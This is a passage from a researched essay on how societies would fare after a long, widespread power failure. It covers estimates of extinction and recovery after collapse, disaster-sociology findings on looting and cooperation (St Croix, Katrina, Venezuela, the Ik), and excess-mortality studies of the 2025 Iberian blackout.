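Quarantelli also argued, in *Disasters and Catastrophes*, that catastrophes differ from disasters in kind as well as in size. A catastrophe can hit a whole region at once, so that neighbouring communities cannot help and local emergency services stop working. He listed things that willing neighbours cannot do, including major surgery, testing water for pollution and restoring electric power. These are among the things people would need most after losing the grid.

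Some sociologists now think the field became too optimistic. Tierney has criticised its "good news" frame, which researchers adopted partly to counter myths about panic and looting. Later studies found lasting mental illness among some survivors and more violence against women. They also found that communities are more likely to split when people can blame someone for the disaster, which could matter if an attack or a company's negligence brought down the grid.

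The Cold War researchers had similar doubts from the start. A late-1950s memorandum on shelter research listed what made nuclear war unlike the disasters they had studied, including weeks of passive waiting and an attack on all of society instead of part of it. Fritz had faith in human adaptability, but he told the 1960 conference that a nation could not improvise its survival after such an attack. He wanted the federal government to assign every citizen to a community shelter in advance, with a planned mix of skills in each, so that each group could support itself when it came out.

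## The case that humanity would survive with great losses

The first two positions disagree mainly about how many people would die. Researchers who study global catastrophes, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, also ask whether enough people would survive for humanity to continue and whether their descendants could rebuild an industrial society. The researchers in this section accept that billions might die. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, for example, includes an estimate of more than five billion casualties from a full-scale nuclear war. But these researchers think extinction would be unlikely and recovery possible.

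Researchers care about the difference between extinction and survival with great losses partly because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. As 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* summarises it, Parfit thought extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99 per cent of people, because it would prevent all future generations from living. Researchers use the term "existential catastrophe" for extinction and also, according to Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, for a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

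Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of volcanic eruptions, asteroids and other natural dangers. Based on this record, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of nature causing extinction or irreversible collapse in the next century is only 1 in 10,000, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). The record is also good evidence that people can live without industry, although those who did so had learned how from their parents.

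William MacAskill, another philosopher, discusses collapse in a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which the channel A Happier World summarises in its video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* In a comment on the video, Haydn Belfield said he had concluded in his own chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely.

### From billions of survivors to a few groups

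Luisa Rodriguez gives the most detailed version of this argument in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020). By "civilizational collapse" she means a worldwide technological collapse that lasts more than six months and brings down governments too. She considers three catastrophes that might cause one.

| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
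|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

The first case, in which a pandemic kills half of humanity, most resembles a long blackout because roads, buildings and machines survive. Rodriguez doubted that infrastructure would fail everywhere in this case, but she assumed it did and worked out what would follow.

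Some survivors would already know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez estimated that there are between one and two billion subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for their own households. If half of them survived the pandemic and only a tenth of those still had land, seed and tools, at least 50 million would remain. The number of farmers comes from published statistics, but the one-tenth figure is her own cautious guess, which one commenter on the essay thought was much too low.

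Everyone else would depend on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls the time these supplies would last the "grace period". She calculated that they would support billions of people for several months to a year, or hundreds of millions or fewer for perhaps a decade, if people ate 2,100 kilocalories a day and no food spoiled. She warned that her sources for this calculation were particularly poor. She guessed that 5 to 25 per cent of people with no experience of farming, hunting or gathering could stay alive during the grace period while they learned.

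Rodriguez knew that disaster sociologists usually find that people cooperate, but she did not expect cooperation to last among people with no hope of outside help. She expected armed groups to seize supplies and let others starve until the remaining population could live on what was left. She thought fighting would then mostly stop, because it would be more dangerous than sharing. A commenter replied that two groups that want peace may still fight, because each fears the other will attack first. Another pointed out that people also fight for revenge.

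Rodriguez's best guess was that violence and hunger would reduce the four billion survivors of the pandemic to between 10 and 100 million. That is a death rate of 97.5 to 99.75 per cent, higher than the 90 per cent in the American forecast. Elsewhere in the essay she allowed that hundreds of millions, or even a few billion, might learn to survive. All these estimates rule out extinction, but they are too far apart for an ordinary person to learn much from them about their own chances.

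One commenter strongly disagreed with the lower range, arguing that if half the population died and nothing else broke, each survivor would have twice as much stored food, good farmland and machinery. Half the usual workforce could harvest the crops already in the fields. The Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another commenter thought industry would probably collapse, because workers would stay at home for fear of infection, and hand tools and animal-drawn equipment would take time to make. Neither commenter's view has a modern example to support it.

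A long blackout could also cause meltdowns at some of the world's roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors. Some reactors need electric pumps to keep their fuel cool, and their backup generators could eventually break down. Rodriguez had no good estimate of how many would melt down, but she argued that some regions would be far enough away to stay safe. Australia, for instance, has one reactor and covers 7.7 million square kilometres, while the Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 160,000.

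### Why it is hard to kill every group

Suppose the survivors live in n separate groups, and each group has the same chance p of dying out, whatever happens to the others. The chance that every group dies out is then pⁿ. The table applies this formula to the worst of the three cases, with 800,000 survivors.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance of extinction if p is 99% | Chance of extinction if p is 90% |
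|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 80 | 45% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 92% | 43% |

Many small groups are safer for the species than a few large ones if each group is equally likely to die out, but a large group is less likely to die out than a small one. Rodriguez thought the chance of dying out could be at most 90 per cent for a group of 10,000 and 80 per cent for a group of 100,000. At 80 per cent, the chance that eight groups of 100,000 would all die out is about 17 per cent. Her estimates are judgements, since nobody has measured how often groups of modern city-dwellers die out after losing their infrastructure.

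The calculation also assumes that the groups fail independently. Rodriguez gave reasons to expect this, such as distance, limited travel and differences in skills, but also reasons to doubt it. A nuclear winter (the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) would affect every group at once, and survivors might crowd into one habitable region, where a single disaster could reach them all.

If there is a probability c that one event kills every group, the chance of extinction becomes c + (1 − c)pⁿ. With 800 groups and p at 99 per cent, the second term is tiny, so the chance of extinction is almost exactly c. If c is 5 per cent, spreading people among thousands more groups cannot bring the risk below 5 per cent. This makes c the most important number in the argument, and Rodriguez did not estimate it directly.

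In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim worries more about linked failures. He argues that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility could itself be a source of existential risk.

### The smallest population that can persist

Rodriguez put the minimum viable population for humans, the smallest that can sustain itself over the long term, at between 100 and 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A single couple would be too few because their descendants would have to inbreed, which makes harmful inherited conditions more common. An expert told Live Science that a population in the low hundreds could probably survive for many centuries.

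Some historical evidence supports this view. Rodriguez cites genetic research that traces the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but the population still grew quickly. However, they lived among larger societies that had farms, tools and trade. The figure of 100 to 1,000 people is mainly about genetic diversity, and an isolated group of that size could still die in one bad winter.

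Very small groups would have to find one another. If 800,000 survivors lived in evenly spread bands of ten, each band would have an area about the size of the English county of Oxfordshire. Groups of 100 would each have an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez expected many of them to meet within a generation, at rivers, along roads or while searching cities for supplies. She ignored oceans and mountains in her calculation and assumed that people wanted to meet, which they might not if they feared infection.

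Rodriguez thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She reported spending 5 to 10 hours on survival without infrastructure, 1 to 2 hours on violence in each of the first two cases, and about an hour each on the spread of groups and on natural disasters. She described the essay as a first step.

Timothy Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, also thought survivors might live in small, isolated communities without global trade, each having to feed itself and rebuild alone. They proposed stockpiling food, especially where people are likely to survive, such as the rural highlands of the equatorial Andes. They also proposed protecting libraries and schools to preserve knowledge if institutions broke down.

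### Food without farming

If farming failed everywhere, a country with working industry could perhaps make food in factories. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Adin Richards, 2025) examines a case in which every crop in the United States dies at once, none can be regrown and trade stops. Stored food would last about 22 months if the crops died in September, before the main harvest, and nearly 70 months if they died in December. Both figures assume strict rationing, less waste and no use of grain for animals or fuel.

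Richards thought the best replacement would be edible bacteria that feed on natural gas. Companies already produce these bacteria for animal feed. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16 per cent of its natural gas and 6 per cent of its electricity. Growing enough crops under lamps would take almost seven times all the electricity the country generates. Before the stored food ran out, engineers would have to build more than 700 factories, at a cost of about $530 billion. Current products don't provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

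Natural gas output, steel production and the energy needs of existing factories can be measured. But Richards had to judge whether the country could organise the construction in time, and he based that judgement partly on how quickly American car makers switched to building warplanes in the Second World War. He concluded that some countries may already be able to survive almost any agricultural disaster "as long as modern industry remains intact".

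A technological collapse would remove that condition. By Richards's figures, one factory would cost roughly $730 million and feed about 450,000 people. It would need a steady supply of gas and electricity, stainless-steel tanks, centrifuges, mineral nutrients and spare parts. A community of a few thousand could not make most of these, and it would struggle to replace worn parts even if it scavenged the equipment for a smaller factory. Survivors without industry would need to farm, fish or gather their food.

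### Could survivors rebuild industry?

Rodriguez addressed this question in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020. She published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. The draft draws heavily on *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology by the British scientist Lewis Dartnell.

Survivors would start with far more than the first farmers had. They would have domesticated crops, with seed vaults as a backup. Abandoned cities would be full of refined metal, so blacksmiths could melt down scrap long before anyone needed to smelt ore. Precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years to develop, but a survivor could use one salvaged screw to make many more. During the Bosnian War in the 1990s, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and other scavenged parts.

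About 700,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor are allied with a country that does. About 80,000 are in countries that are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. These numbers are well supported, but it is much less certain that people could learn enough from the books.

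The strongest objection is that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal that Britain industrialised with and the shallow oil that later economies grew on. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, concluded that rebuilding without them might be possible but would be extremely difficult. Windmills and dams could generate electricity, but furnaces need very high temperatures. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, he explains that there are "few good options but to burn stuff", because heating a blast furnace would be difficult even with concentrated sunlight.

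Dartnell proposed replacing fossil fuels with charcoal, which people can make from trees that grow back. Lall (2015) reports in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* that Dartnell gave the example of Brazil, where iron makers already use charcoal. But making charcoal takes a lot of forest, and people may need the same land to grow food.

Rodriguez replied that plenty of coal is still easy to reach. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons from the surface, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. But the mine used enormous modern machines, and survivors might live thousands of kilometres away. The reply also weakens with every year of mining. MacAskill made a similar exception in 2022, writing that recovery was likely unless people had used up all the fossil fuels.

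Nobody knows how long recovery would take, because industrialisation has happened only once. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expected it to return quickly. For industry, she assumed a typical wait of 10,000 years and then estimated how much faster survivors could go. She multiplied five factors: materials (0.5 to 1.5), knowledge (1.1 to 2), population growth (1.1 to 3), surviving institutions and values (5 to 10), and possible hostility to technology (0.9 to 1). Together they make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years.

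She called the largest factor, institutions and values, "very speculative". Without it, the same calculation gives about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her pessimistic version, in which the first industrial revolution was a lucky accident, gives 1,000 to 33,000 years even with that factor.

Rodriguez then asked whether survivors would die out from natural causes before they recovered. Based on how long the human genus has existed, the risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, close to the rate implied by Ord's figure for a century. At that rate, the chance of recovery is at least 97 per cent. At 1 in 14,000 a year, a cautious upper limit based only on our own species, it falls to between 32 and 93 per cent in the pessimistic version. Neither estimate includes the possibility that survivors last for thousands of years without ever industrialising. By the time she published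 the draft, she had come to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

"Recovery" can also mean several things. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that researchers rarely define it, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once it regains the technology that could cause its collapse. A society that met this definition could still be poor, brutal or close to another disaster. *Population After a Catastrophe* accepts that some groups would probably survive the first decades, but argues that a much smaller humanity would be less resilient and might keep bad values for a very long time.

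## Do people cooperate or turn on one another?

Disaster sociologists expect most people to help one another when ordinary services fail, but the EMP Commission and Rodriguez expected cooperation to break down once people went hungry. Researchers often test these predictions by looking for looting, because shopkeepers and police notice it and journalists report it. The test is imperfect because a parent who takes milk from an abandoned shop can be counted in the same statistics as a gang that empties a jeweller's.

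### Looting in disasters and in riots

Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, argued that people who expect looting after a disaster are usually thinking of riots, such as those in American cities in the late 1960s. The table lists the differences he found between disasters and riots.

| | Riots | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| How common looting is | Widespread | Rare |
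| How people do it | Openly and in groups | Secretly, alone or in small groups |
| Who does it | Local residents | Mostly outsiders |
| What the neighbours think | Many approve | They strongly condemn it |

Quarantelli wrote that there is often no looting in a typical disaster, though 70 to 90 per cent of local people hear stories about it. When looting does happen, the few thieves sometimes include members of the security forces who came to prevent it.

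He also found that overall crime usually falls during the emergency. Officers busy with rescues record fewer offences, so police figures alone are weak evidence, but surveys of residents show no rise either. In the areas of Japan worst hit by the 2011 tsunami, recorded crime fell by about 18 per cent from the previous year, compared with under 7 per cent nationally.

Violence at home seems to rise after some disasters, even though neighbours can be unusually kind to one another in public. *Forecasting Crime During Disaster* (Van Brown, 2026) cites research showing that requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz, California, rose by 50 per cent after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989. Calls for help with domestic violence also rose by 50 per cent after Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

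Quarantelli limited his claim to Western industrial countries, and warned that where theft is already common, it may simply continue after a disaster. In *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), he accepted that mass looting could happen in a catastrophe if other conditions favoured it. He told Reason, for *Nightmare in New Orleans*, that researchers had found four American cases: New York's blackout of 1977, St Croix in 1989, the area around Homestead, Florida, in 1992 and New Orleans in 2005. These exceptions matter more here than the many calm disasters because several of them were closer to a technological collapse, in that local services had failed and survivors did not know when help would come.

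### St Croix in 1989 and the Virgin Islands in 2017

Hurricane Hugo struck St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, on 17 September 1989. It destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of homes, so people could not move in with nearby relatives the way people usually do after a disaster. Over three days hundreds of people emptied the shops of everything from food to video recorders, according to Deseret News' *St. Croix Struggling in Aftermath of Hugo* (1989).

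After a hurricane hit St. Croix, some police officers and National Guard members joined in the looting. More than 200 prisoners got out of prison, and a federal official didn't know whether they had escaped or been released (Los Angeles Times' *St. Croix Chaos Subsides as U.S. Troops Arrive*). President George H. W. Bush sent 1,100 troops. Police charged about 20 people with looting, including a police captain and the vice-president of a local bank (Los Angeles Times' *Troops Sent In After Hurricane Leave St. Croix*).

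Hugo also did great damage in Puerto Rico and the Carolinas, where there was no mass looting. Quarantelli visited St Croix three times to find out why it was different. He pointed to the gap between rich tourists and poor residents, to youth gangs that already committed petty crime, and to a corrupt and ineffective police force. According to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006), he also thought it mattered that the government had stopped functioning and that nobody knew when help would arrive. He still concluded that helpful behaviour far outweighed looting. Much of what people took was food and other necessities, and most of the rumours of murder and armed robbery were false, exaggerated or impossible to verify.

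Poverty cannot explain why a bank's vice-president might loot, but one arrest is weak evidence about the rest of the crowd. A better test of Quarantelli's explanation came in September 2017, when two Category 5 hurricanes, Irma and Maria, hit the Virgin Islands within two weeks. Outside help was slow, and electricity and essential health services took two to three months to return.

Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse interviewed 68 people there two months after Maria: 30 householders, 20 business owners, 15 police officers and three senior officials. A third of the householders believed people had looted, mainly because they remembered earlier hurricanes. But none had been burgled or knew a neighbour who had, and the police officers knew of no looted businesses. Recorded burglaries were 4 per cent higher than in the year before the storms. They rose for four months and then fell sharply,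 which the researchers attributed to people taking what they needed until aid arrived.

A study of businesses on St Thomas and St John is some of the best evidence that people can stay cooperative for months without power. However, the islands had an early curfew and National Guard patrols, which many of the business owners thought had protected them. The study is weaker evidence about St Croix because it describes businesses on the other two islands.

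### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

When Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, newspapers described a city controlled by armed gangs. Tierney and colleagues collected articles from three newspapers over the first two weeks and found that reporters first wrote about survivors as if they were rioters, then compared the city with wartime Iraq. A House of Representatives committee later investigated many of the claims for *A Failure of Initiative* (2006).

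| What people said at the time | What investigators later found |
|---|---|
| Mayor Ray Nagin said "hundreds of armed gang members" were raping and killing people in the Superdome, a stadium used as a shelter | Six people died there, none of them through crime. Police made two arrests, and nobody could find a victim or witness willing to report a rape |
| Gunmen shot at rescue helicopters | No helicopter had a bullet hole. Trapped people may have fired into the air to attract rescuers |
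| A freezer at the Convention Center, another shelter, held 30 to 40 bodies | Workers recovered four bodies from the whole building |

Searches of the crowds also suggested that most people were peaceful. Guards found 50 weapons among the 25,000 to 30,000 people who entered the Superdome, and 13 among 19,000 who left the Convention Center. But some crimes probably went unrecorded, because victims had no working police station to go to and buses soon scattered the witnesses across the country. One police captain said he had seen muzzle flashes at the Convention Center and a body with puncture wounds.

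State police told the committee that major looting was mostly limited to the area around Canal Street, in the city centre, and was over by 30 August, the day after the hurricane. Many looters could not carry or store what they had taken, and police found televisions and other appliances a few blocks away, still in their boxes. The city's police could do little because the flood had wrecked their headquarters, most of their vehicles and the emergency call centre, and hundreds of the 1,750 officers were missing. Nearly 100 of the missing officers were stranded, many on rooftops. The jails had flooded too, so officers let many looters go.

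*Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (2006), by Barsky, Trainor and Torres, draws on 64 interviews conducted in Louisiana in September 2005. Interviewees gave very different accounts of the looting. A railway police officer guessed that three-quarters of the looters took things they needed to survive, while a woman who had fled New Orleans thought that four-fifths took luxuries. The researchers found no agreed line between looting and "appropriating", their term for taking property for emergency use. South of the city, a sheriff's officers broke into shops to feed about 400 people in a shelter, and the sheriff later asked the owners to forgive him. New Orleans residents drove off with water trucks and gave the water away.

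It is unclear from the statistics how much people stole in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Barsky and colleagues suggested that theft had fallen, because a temporary jail had recorded only 237 looting arrests by 28 September, while the city had averaged almost 49 thefts and burglaries a day in 2004. But this compares arrests with reported crimes, and most people had left the city. *School Kids and Oil Rigs* (Frailing and Harper, 2010) used burglary as a stand-in for looting and compared Katrina with the hurricanes of 1947 and 1965. Burglary rates were significantly higher around Katrina, in the month before the storm as well as the month after, so New Orleans already had a worse burglary problem before it flooded.

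Some of the best-documented violence after Hurricane Katrina came from people who thought they were defending New Orleans. On 4 September police officers shot six unarmed people on and around the Danziger Bridge, killing two. In Algiers Point, a neighbourhood that had not flooded, more than a dozen mostly white residents armed themselves, blocked the streets and organised patrols (ProPublica's *Charges Filed in Post-Katrina Shooting*). One of them later pleaded guilty to shooting at three Black men trying to reach an evacuation point.

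The rumours also slowed the relief effort. About 1,000 staff of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, turned back on 31 August because of security fears. Lorry drivers refused to enter the city without military escorts, which took troops away from other relief work.

### Haiti in 2010

The earthquake of January 2010 destroyed much of Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti, where more than half the population lived on less than a dollar a day. Thousands of inmates escaped from the main prison. After attacks on aid deliveries, food lorries needed armed escorts. Police stood aside while a crowd killed at least one man it accused of looting. In most of the city, however, journalists saw people carrying bodies, building shelters and sharing what food they had.

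A household survey led by the researcher Athena Kolbe, also published in 2010, estimated that nearly 11,000 people were sexually assaulted in the city in the first six weeks, most of them women and girls. Kolbe's team scaled the figure up from a sample, so the true number could be quite different. But a count of looted shops would not include this violence, which is a serious objection to measuring social order by looting alone.

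People looted shops on a large scale in the Chilean city of Concepción after an earthquake the following month, although Chile was much richer than Haiti. Researchers who compared Chilean regions linked the looting to lower trust among Concepción's residents before the earthquake.

### Blackouts in New York and Venezuela

New York City has had three large blackouts since 1965. Van Brown found no widespread crime in the blackouts of 1965 and 2003. In July 1977, however, people looted and set fires until the power returned about 25 hours later. Police made more than 3,700 arrests, and the blackout cost the city about $300 million. A Harlem rioter told Newsweek that people had "made a mistake" in 1965 and would make up for it this time.

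Van Brown attributes the difference to what criminologists call strain, the pressure on people who cannot reach ordinary goals by lawful means. New York nearly went bankrupt in 1975. Its poverty rate rose from 14.5 per cent in 1969 to 20.2 per cent in 1979, and an official inquiry had found serious police corruption. New Orleans had similar problems before Katrina. Its murder rate in 2004 was 59 per 100,000 people, compared with seven in New York.

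This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Van Brown mainly compares two places that both had serious crime, so the comparison cannot show how many poor and badly policed cities stay calm. By Van Brown's own account, poverty in New York was still high in 1999, four years before the calm blackout of 2003. There was also plenty of anger at the time of the 1965 blackout, since Harlem had rioted the year before.

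The time of day probably made a difference. Under routine activity theory, which Van Brown also discusses, a crime needs a willing offender, a tempting target and nobody to guard it. The 1965 blackout began at about half past five in the evening, when many shopkeepers were still in their shops. In 2003 the power failed just after four on a summer afternoon, so owners had hours of daylight to lock up. In 1977 it failed at about half past nine on a hot night, when most shops were shut and their owners had gone home. A long blackout would include many nights, so an early start would give little protection.

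Venezuela's blackout, which began on 7 March 2019, is a better comparison for a national failure. It affected all 23 states and lasted more than five days in most of the country, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *Blackouts in Venezuela*. Water pumps, public transport and communications failed, and people collected water from leaking drainage pipes. Looters emptied hundreds of shops as food rotted. The worst looting was in Maracaibo, the country's second-largest city.

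The buildings were intact and the country still had a government, an army and police, so looting on this scale does not require a ruined city. But Venezuela was already in a severe economic crisis. Many people were short of food, and hyperinflation had made cash so scarce that Venezuelans paid for most things by card. When the card terminals stopped working, even people with money in the bank could not buy food. A healthier economy might have had less looting, though any modern country would have the same problem with payments.

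### Does cooperation last?

The psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris found that people receive a great deal of help just after a disaster. Over the following months and years, they become less confident that others would help them if they needed it, and they see less of friends and neighbours. The helpers are often victims themselves, who become tired, run out of things to give or move away.

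In *A Test of the Social Support Deterioration Model in the Context of Natural Disaster* (1993), Kaniasty and Norris used interviews with 222 older people in Kentucky. Researchers had interviewed them before a severe flood in 1984, so the study could measure change instead of relying on memory. People who suffered more from the flood reported larger declines in social support, and these declines accounted for part of the rise in their depression.

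In a study published in 1996, researchers interviewed 498 survivors of Hurricane Hugo and 404 of Hurricane Andrew, twice each over about two years. Survivors who had received more help kept more of their confidence in others, so generosity in the first weeks may make cooperation last longer. But in North and South Carolina after Hugo, Black survivors and those with less education received less help than others with similar losses.

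These studies measured how supported people felt in places where shops and power had returned. They show that the early feeling of support fades, but not that people then start to steal from one another.

When people have someone to blame, cooperation can give way to what the sociologist William Freudenburg called a "corrosive community", in which residents distrust officials, companies and one another. A well-studied example is Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town near where the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled millions of gallons of oil in 1989. Some residents earned so much from the clean-up that their neighbours called them "spillionaires", while others refused to work for Exxon.

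In *Disaster, Litigation, and the Corrosive Community* (2004), Steven Picou, Brent Marshall and Duane Gill analysed a survey made three and a half years after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Involvement in the lawsuit against Exxon and stress from it were among the main predictors of distress and of the belief that the spill had damaged the community. The case continued until 2008.

People in a technological collapse could look for someone to blame. After the Tokyo earthquake of 1923, rumours spread that Koreans were poisoning wells and starting fires. Vigilantes, police and soldiers murdered Korean residents, and estimates of the number killed range from a few hundred to more than 6,000. Neighbourhood patrols, which could be a sign of cooperation elsewhere, carried out many of the killings.

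### Social capital and survival

Social capital means the ties, trust and habits of mutual help among people in a community. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich has tried to measure whether it helps people survive and recover. In a 2012 study of 39 Tokyo neighbourhoods after the 1923 earthquake, he used measures of civic activity, such as voter turnout, as signs of social capital. These were better predictors of how quickly a neighbourhood's population recovered than earthquake damage, wealth, education or population density. He also matched similar neighbourhoods with one another to reduce the chance that some other difference explained the result.

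*The Physical and Social Determinants of Mortality in the 3.11 Tsunami* (2015), by Aldrich and the economist Yasuyuki Sawada, compared 133 towns, cities and villages in north-eastern Japan, where the share of residents who died in 2011 ranged from none to about 10 per cent. The height of the tsunami strongly affected the death rate. Places with more social capital lost fewer people, probably because neighbours helped the old and sick to reach high ground.

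Aldrich could not observe trust directly, so he used indirect measures that differed from study to study. In the tsunami study, he treated a low crime rate as a sign of social capital, but a safe town may also have better roads or a more capable local government, which could themselves save lives. Because the measures differ, nobody can combine the results into one estimate of how many lives a given amount of trust would save. The tsunami findings also may not apply to a long technological failure, since carrying a neighbour uphill takes minutes and sharing food may go on for months.

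Aldrich found that strong ties can harm outsiders too. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, well-organised village councils in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, got aid quickly for their members. Women, migrants, Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system) often received less. In New Orleans, Aldrich and Kevin Crook found that areas with higher voter turnout got fewer of the trailer parks needed to house people whose homes had flooded. If food ran short over a wide area, close-knit towns might feed their own people well and turn everyone else away.

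### The Ik and the effects of hunger

Hunger strains cooperation more than a storm does. In *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980), the anthropologist Robert Dirks compared accounts of famines and described three stages. At first people become more active and often more generous. As the shortage continues, they share with fewer people, usually close relatives. Near starvation, even families may stop sharing.

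The most famous account of the last stage is *The Mountain People* (1972), by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. He lived in the mid-1960s among the Ik, a small group in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. In the book, parents put children out of the house at about the age of three, young people take food from the mouths of the old, and people laugh at one another's misfortunes. Turnbull thought hunger had revealed how shallow human kindness is. He recommended that the Ugandan government scatter the Ik across the country in small groups, so that their culture would disappear.

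Other anthropologists objected to both the recommendation and the evidence. Bernd Heine, a linguist who worked among the Ik in the early 1980s, published a detailed reply in 1985. He found that Turnbull had known little of the language and had relied on some informants who were not Ik. Turnbull had described the Ik as hunters whom the government had forced to give up hunting, but Heine found they had long been farmers. Heine also saw a much more cooperative society than the one in the book.

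Cathryn Townsend and colleagues later tested Ik generosity with the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say (*Generosity Among the Ik of Uganda*, 2020). Ik players gave about as much as the average player elsewhere. They gave more when the researchers reminded them of Ik beliefs about sharing and about spirits that punish selfishness.

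Townsend and colleagues accepted that Turnbull might have seen real selfishness, since he was there during a severe famine, but they rejected his claim that it was part of the culture. If they're right, extreme hunger can stop people from sharing, but they start again once they have enough to eat. That is encouraging about whether survivors could rebuild a society, but less so about how many people would live through the first winter.

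### What predicts cooperation

People seem most likely to cooperate when they have some food and water and know roughly when help will come. It also helps if the police are honest and still working, if theft was uncommon beforehand, and if people trust neighbours outside their own group. Blame makes cooperation harder. Food and water probably matter most in a long emergency. After Hurricane Katrina, officials in one Mississippi county told a House committee that security problems largely disappeared once they could hand out limited amounts of food, ice and water.

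These conditions tend to occur together, so researchers cannot easily tell which matter most. The list is also based on a few cases, many of which became famous because order broke down. The table compares the blackouts discussed here.

| Place and year | How long the power was off | Area affected | Widespread looting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1965 | Up to about 13 hours | Much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario | No |
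| New York, 1977 | About 25 hours | One city | Yes |
| St Croix, 1989 | Months for many homes | One island | Yes |
| New York, 2003 | About a day | Parts of eight US states and Ontario | No |
| New Orleans, 2005 | Weeks to months | Part of the Gulf Coast | Yes, mostly in the city centre |
| US Virgin Islands, 2017 | Two to three months | The whole territory | No |
| Venezuela, 2019 | More than five days in most places | The whole country | Yes |

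Venezuela is the only country in the table that lost power almost everywhere, and most of it had electricity again within about a week. The outages that lasted for months were on islands or in part of one region, and the rest of the United States could send food, troops and repair crews. None of these cases shows how people would behave if a whole country lost power for a year. They might then be as hungry as the Ik were in the 1960s and have no reason to expect help.

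## Who dies when the power fails, and how

Blackouts can kill people even when everyone behaves well. An oxygen machine stops, an ambulance arrives late, or a family lights a barbecue indoors to keep warm and dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. Epidemiologists have estimated the number of such deaths in outages lasting from ten hours to several months. These estimates are the best direct evidence of how quickly people die without electricity, but they all come from places that could still get food, fuel and medicine from elsewhere.

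### How researchers count the deaths

Official counts start from individual deaths. In Texas, a medical examiner, justice of the peace or doctor has to link each death to the disaster, ideally on a form completed within 24 hours, according to state guidance (Texas DSHS, *Disaster-Related Mortality Surveillance*). This is easy if someone froze or breathed in generator fumes, but much harder if an outage made an existing illness worse, because the death certificate will probably mention only the illness.

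Researchers estimate excess deaths by using deaths in earlier years to predict how many people would die, then subtracting that number from the number who did. They don't need to know why any particular person died.

García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used Spain's daily monitoring system for deaths to study the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. From 28 to 30 April, 3,630 people died in Spain, 147 (4.2 per cent) more than the 3,483 the model predicted. The prediction had a 95 per cent range of 3,300 to 3,665, which puts the excess between −35 and 330, so the blackout may have killed a few hundred people or nobody.

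Estimates of excess deaths miss small death tolls. Hurricane Harvey killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017, but BuzzFeed News (2021) found no clear excess, because thousands of Texans die in an ordinary week. The estimates also cannot separate deaths caused by a blackout from deaths caused by anything else that happened at the same time, such as a cold spell.

### Outages of ten hours to a few days

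A blackout cut power in Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. García-García and colleagues found 20 fewer deaths than expected in Spain that day, then 84 and 83 more than expected on the next two days. They were cautious about the cause because, of the 162 spring days they compared over six years, 11 began a three-day excess larger than the one after the blackout.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, found stronger evidence. They trained three models on deaths in 22 regions of Spain and Portugal from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, public holidays and COVID-19, and used the one that best predicted deaths on other days. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a range of 28 to 300, while officials had confirmed seven. In Portugal they estimated six, with a range of −65 to 73, so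 they found no sign that the blackout raised deaths there. They couldn't tell whether shorter outages, better care for the elderly or something else explained this.

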